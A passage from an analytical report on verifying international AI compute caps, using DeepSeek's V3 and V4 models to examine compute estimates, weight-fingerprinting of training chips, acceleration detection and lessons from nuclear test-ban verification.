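Some observers doubted the training figures, and reports circulated that DeepSeek had 50,000 Nvidia Hopper-generation chips. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Amodei repeated that number, citing the research firm SemiAnalysis, but warned that nobody could be certain of it. He also corrected his earlier references in interviews to 50,000 H100s, because the reported stock was a mixture of H100s, H800s and H20s. US rules had always barred H100s from China, but had allowed H800s until October 2023 and still allowed H20s at the time.

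The large stock and the small training run do not contradict each other. V3's cluster would have been about 4% of 50,000 chips, and a developer also needs chips for experiments, for other models and for serving users. A stock of chips only limits what a company could have done. If all 50,000 had worked as fast as the chips in V3's cluster, they could have repeated V3's pre-training in just over two days or completed a run of 10^26 FLOP in about ten weeks. (The true capacity would have been lower, since H20s are slower at training.)

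### What outsiders could check

V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the rule C ≈ 6ND gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Spread over the reported pre-training hours, that is about 340 trillion operations per second for each chip, or 35% of an H800's peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic. Large training runs commonly achieve something like that. (DeepSeek did part of the work in 8-bit arithmetic, for which the peak is twice as high.)

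*LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) applies its formulas to the model's design and a training set of about the reported size, and gets 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP and about 2.5 million GPU-hours, which is within roughly 10% of DeepSeek's figure. It also points out that the common rule of 20 training tokens per parameter, applied to all 671 billion of V3's parameters, gives 13.4 trillion tokens, close to the 14.8 trillion reported. But developers often ignore that rule, so the match is not evidence of how much text DeepSeek used.

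These checks show that DeepSeek's numbers are consistent with each other. They would not reveal a training run longer than DeepSeek reported, because the token count comes from DeepSeek. Amodei noted in a footnote that outsiders can verify the model's size, since its weights are public, but not the number of training tokens.

The next table shows whether V3's performance could have filled the gap. It lists the compute inferred from V3's score of 133.1 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, using three reference models with known or estimated compute and the average slope of 9.2 points per tenfold increase in compute. The last column adjusts for training recipes in general becoming about six times as efficient each year.

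| Reference model | Inferred compute for V3 (FLOP) | Multiple of reported compute | Multiple after allowing for progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 1.6 × 10^26 | 49x | 2x |
| Llama 3.1-70B (July 2024) | 5.3 × 10^25 | 16x | 8x |
| Llama 3.1-405B (July 2024) | 1.1 × 10^26 | 32x | 15x |

With the scatter used above, a comparison of two models from different developers needs an alarm threshold of about 15x to keep false alarms at 5%. An inspector who used Llama 3.1-405B as the reference would have come close to accusing DeepSeek of hiding more than nine tenths of its compute, but would have seen nothing unusual with GPT-4 as the reference.

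### Amodei's reply

Amodei argued that V3's cost was no surprise. He guessed that the cost of a given model quality fell about fourfold a year, so by the time of V3, a model as good as GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet should have cost three or four times less than they did. He judged V3 to be worse than those two by roughly a factor of two in compute, so on trend it should have cost about eight times less.

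Dario Amodei said only that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost "a few $10M's" to train. Eight times DeepSeek's $5.6 million is about $45 million, which fits his figure. He judged DeepSeek to be on trend at best.

Amodei heads a competitor of DeepSeek, and his essay argues for stricter export controls, so he had reasons to play the achievement down. He also assumed the $5.6 million figure was correct, so his argument can't confirm it. But if the trend is right, the model is about as good as its declared compute predicts, which gives an inspector no reason to suspect that more was used.

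Later evidence hasn't settled how much compute V3 took. In January 2026 the US House Select Committee on the CCP (2026) quoted internal Nvidia records that repeat the figure of 2.788 million H800 hours. These records may not be independent confirmation, even though Nvidia's engineers had worked with DeepSeek, because the quoted sentence appears word for word in DeepSeek's own report and Nvidia's staff may have copied it. The figure for the chip stock in January 2025 also still rests on a press report.

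### An ordinary model and restricted chips

DeepSeek's next major model, V4, came out in April 2026. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested the larger version, V4 Pro, and found it about eight months behind the leading American models. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose for its own report, the lag was only about two months. CAISI fixed its own list in advance and included some benchmarks that are not public. On one of these, in which models rewrite software in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 78%.

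CAISI drew no conclusion about training compute, and inferring it from either lag would be risky. Ho and colleagues found that the best models gain 0.55 capability units a year. If that pace still held and training recipes were equal, an eight-month lag would mean that the American models had 8.9 times as much training compute, and a two-month lag would mean 1.7 times, a fivefold difference due only to the choice of benchmarks.

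Meanwhile, evidence about DeepSeek's hardware was coming from news reports. In December 2025 The Information, citing unnamed sources, reported that DeepSeek was using smuggled chips from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation to develop its next model. According to Bloomberg Law's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025), the chips had passed inspection in data centers abroad before smugglers took them apart and shipped them to China. In February 2026 a senior US official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained the model on Blackwells, probably in Inner Mongolia, but would not say how the government knew (*China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban*, 2026). DeepSeek had not yet released the model, so the claim can't have been based on its performance after release.

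In November 2026, Unemployment Labs published *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, which examined the public weights of models from DeepSeek and other Chinese companies and reported physical traces of the hardware used to train them. The method relies on how training begins.

1. A program fills the weights with random numbers, which it generates from a seed.
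2. The way it distributes those numbers among the weights depends on how many processing units the chip has. The count differs between Hopper and Blackwell chips.
3. Training hardly changes some of the weights, so traces of the original numbers survive in the finished model.
4. The researchers try many combinations of seed and chip until one reproduces the surviving numbers.

Six models released since April 2026 matched Blackwell, including both versions of V4. The Vietnamese news site Soha gives the most detailed account of the physical tests in *Phát hiện dấu vết chip NVIDIA Blackwell trong sáu mô hình AI*. The researchers selected 469 rows of weights from the smaller version of V4. A real Blackwell chip reproduced 461 of them, but an H100 could not reproduce them.

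Barik reports in *Did China use export-banned Nvidia chips to train its most advanced AI models?* that the method also gave the right answer for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed their chips. No errors in 24 cases is still compatible with an error rate as high as 12%. Soha notes that the public data did not yet cover V4 Pro and that no outside group had fully repeated the tests on physical chips.

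Even if the finding is right, it identifies only the chip that created the starting weights. DeepSeek could have moved the training to other hardware afterwards, or rented Blackwells in a country where they were legal. The evidence also doesn't measure the amount of compute. Unemployment Labs estimates that five training runs together needed about 12,000 Blackwells (range 7,000 to 22,000). But the lab based this estimate on the size of each model and the data it probably needed, along with assumptions about how long and how efficiently the chips ran, so an inspector who used it to check a compute declaration would be reasoning in a circle.

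For V3, the traces point to Hopper chips, which matches what DeepSeek said. According to Financial Express' *Nvidia’s export-restricted chips, China’s AI rise*, the traces can't distinguish an H800 from an H100, so they don't resolve the 2025 dispute about banned chips.

V4 Pro therefore looked ordinary from its scores alone. It trailed the leading models by about the usual margin for a Chinese model, but other evidence suggested that its developer had access to hardware the US was trying to keep from it. That would breach export policy rather than a compute cap, but an inspector who took ordinary scores as a sign of compliance could miss either kind of violation.

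### Watching a country's models over time

Testers could also follow a country's models for years and look for a change in how fast they improve. This removes one source of error, because if a developer's training recipes have always been better than average, its earlier models will have benefited too.

Ho and colleagues tested how soon an acceleration in capabilities could be detected. They generated artificial benchmark scores in which capabilities began to rise twice as fast at a certain date, then fitted a line with one bend to the strongest models. They counted an acceleration if the line was sufficiently steeper after the bend. With moderate noise, the method detected the doubling within two to three months when every model sped up. Raising the noise from half the usual level to four times that level made detection take about four times as long. Detection was also slower when only a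 quarter of the models sped up, which is closer to the case of a single secret program.

False alarms are a serious problem. When the researchers generated data with no acceleration, the method still reported an acceleration 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% of the time depending on the noise and the length of the record. At the average rate, even if the method never missed a real acceleration, an alarm would raise the probability of one from 5% to only 12%. The researchers recommend treating an alarm as a reason to investigate further, alongside other evidence.

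Many violations would also less than double the pace. At an average slope of 0.168 units per 2.7-fold increase in compute, a state would need a further 26-fold increase every year to double the usual pace through compute alone. Under a cap, a state is more likely to cheat by secretly increasing its compute as it did before. The pace before any cap, with growing compute, was 0.55 units a year. Better recipes alone would still add about 0.3 units a year, with a plausible range of 0.1 to 0.5, so testers would have trouble telling a state that had stopped increasing its compute from one that hadn't.

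In real records, progress also speeds up for reasons other than hidden compute. Ho and colleagues applied their method to actual models and found that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.95 around April 2024, just short of the 2x they required for an alarm. Reasoning models appeared later that year and probably account for part of the faster pace. DeepSeek's models show a sharper jump. R1 came out only about a month after V3 and scored 6.6 points higher, a gain that probably took little extra compute but would take about six months at the frontier's usual pace.

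The declared figures are also an uncertain baseline. Epoch AI found that the training compute of leading Chinese language models had grown 2.9-fold a year since late 2021, compared with 4.8-fold elsewhere. Fitting the Chinese data another way gave 3.5-fold. After three years, the two Chinese trends differ by a factor of 1.8, even if no compute is hidden.

If an inspectorate tests ten honest models a year at a false-alarm rate of 5%, and the errors are independent, each year it has about a 40% chance of raising at least one false alarm. To lower that chance, it would need a stricter rule for each model, which would make real surpluses harder to catch.

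### What verification proposals ask of evaluations

The main proposals for verifying AI agreements use evaluations for a narrower purpose. Baker and colleagues divide verification into four tasks. For declared activity, the two tasks are to check that a state trained its models as it claims and that those models have the properties the rules require. The other two are to account for all the work done in known data centers and to make sure that no hidden data centers exist.

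Evaluations belong to the second task, where inspectors would use them to check, for example, whether a declared model could help someone build a weapon of mass destruction. To find undeclared compute, Baker and colleagues rely on six other kinds of evidence. Three come from hardware: security features built into chips, devices that intercept the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three come from people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Each is supposed to work largely independently of the others, as the calculation with a second source requires. Many of the hardware methods don't yet exist in a form that is secure against a determined state.

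*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed et al., 2024) lists ten ways to detect illegal training runs or data centers. Five need no permission from the suspected state: satellite and heat images, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs records and financial intelligence. Three are inspections of data centers, chip factories and AI developers, and two are functions built into chips that would report the chips' location or unauthorized use. Testing a rival's deployed model isn't on the list, although it would fit among the methods that need no permission. The list isn't meant to be comprehensive, so the omission may mean little.

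These methods work best for large violations. Baker and colleagues study only the use of thousands of advanced chips for several months. V3's pre-training used about 2,000 chips for less than two months, at or below the lower edge of that range, yet it took 3.3 times the compute allowed by a cap of 10^24 FLOP. A run exactly at the cap would take a little over two weeks on the same cluster. Evaluation scores would not make up for this weakness, because a test with the scatter assumed above would flag a run at 3.3 times the cap only about 27% of the time.

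Scores may be most useful for deciding where inspectors look first, as Erben and colleagues suggest for domestic regulators. An unusually strong model could trigger a request for training records or a visit to a data center. Baker and colleagues note that an agreement could treat refusing such a request as a violation in itself, as in nuclear non-proliferation. The accusing state would then not have to prove a compute surplus from scores.

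### How much doubt is acceptable?

Statistics can give the probability of cheating after an alarm, but governments have to decide what probability justifies an accusation. This problem came up repeatedly in negotiations over nuclear tests. Around 1960, seismometers could not always distinguish a small underground explosion from an earthquake, so the United States wanted to inspect suspicious sites in person. By early 1963 it was asking for seven inspections a year, and the Soviet Union would accept no more than three. Seismologists could estimate how many violations each number of inspections would miss, but governments had to decide how many they could tolerate. That year the two countries and Britain banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but left underground testing legal.

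In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. Each side estimated the size of the other's explosions from the strength of their seismic waves, using a formula fitted to explosions of known size. Differences in rock could distort these estimates, much as differences in training recipes can distort estimates of compute. Rock beneath the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan weakened the waves less than rock beneath Nevada, so a formula fitted to Nevada tests made Soviet explosions look too large. Many seismologists objected for this reason when the US government accused the Soviet Union of likely violations in the 1980s.

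The negotiators had expected errors, so they had agreed that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as violations. In 1988 each country let the other's scientists measure an explosion at its test site, which improved both sides' calibration. The treaty came into force in 1990, with new rules for on-site measurement.

Parties to a compute cap would have to make similar choices. Suppose they initially see a 5% chance that a state is cheating. If they cut the test's false-alarm rate from 5% to 1%, an alarm would raise that estimate to 75% instead of 46%, but the test would miss 43% of states with an 18x surplus, up from 20%. A state will prefer the 1% rate if it fears a false accusation and the 5% rate if it fears a secret program.

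Governments may also disagree about how likely cheating was before the test. With the original test, an alarm would raise a government's estimate from 1% to 14%, or from 20% to 80%. Governments could avoid this dispute during a crisis by agreeing beforehand which test result entitles a party to an inspection.
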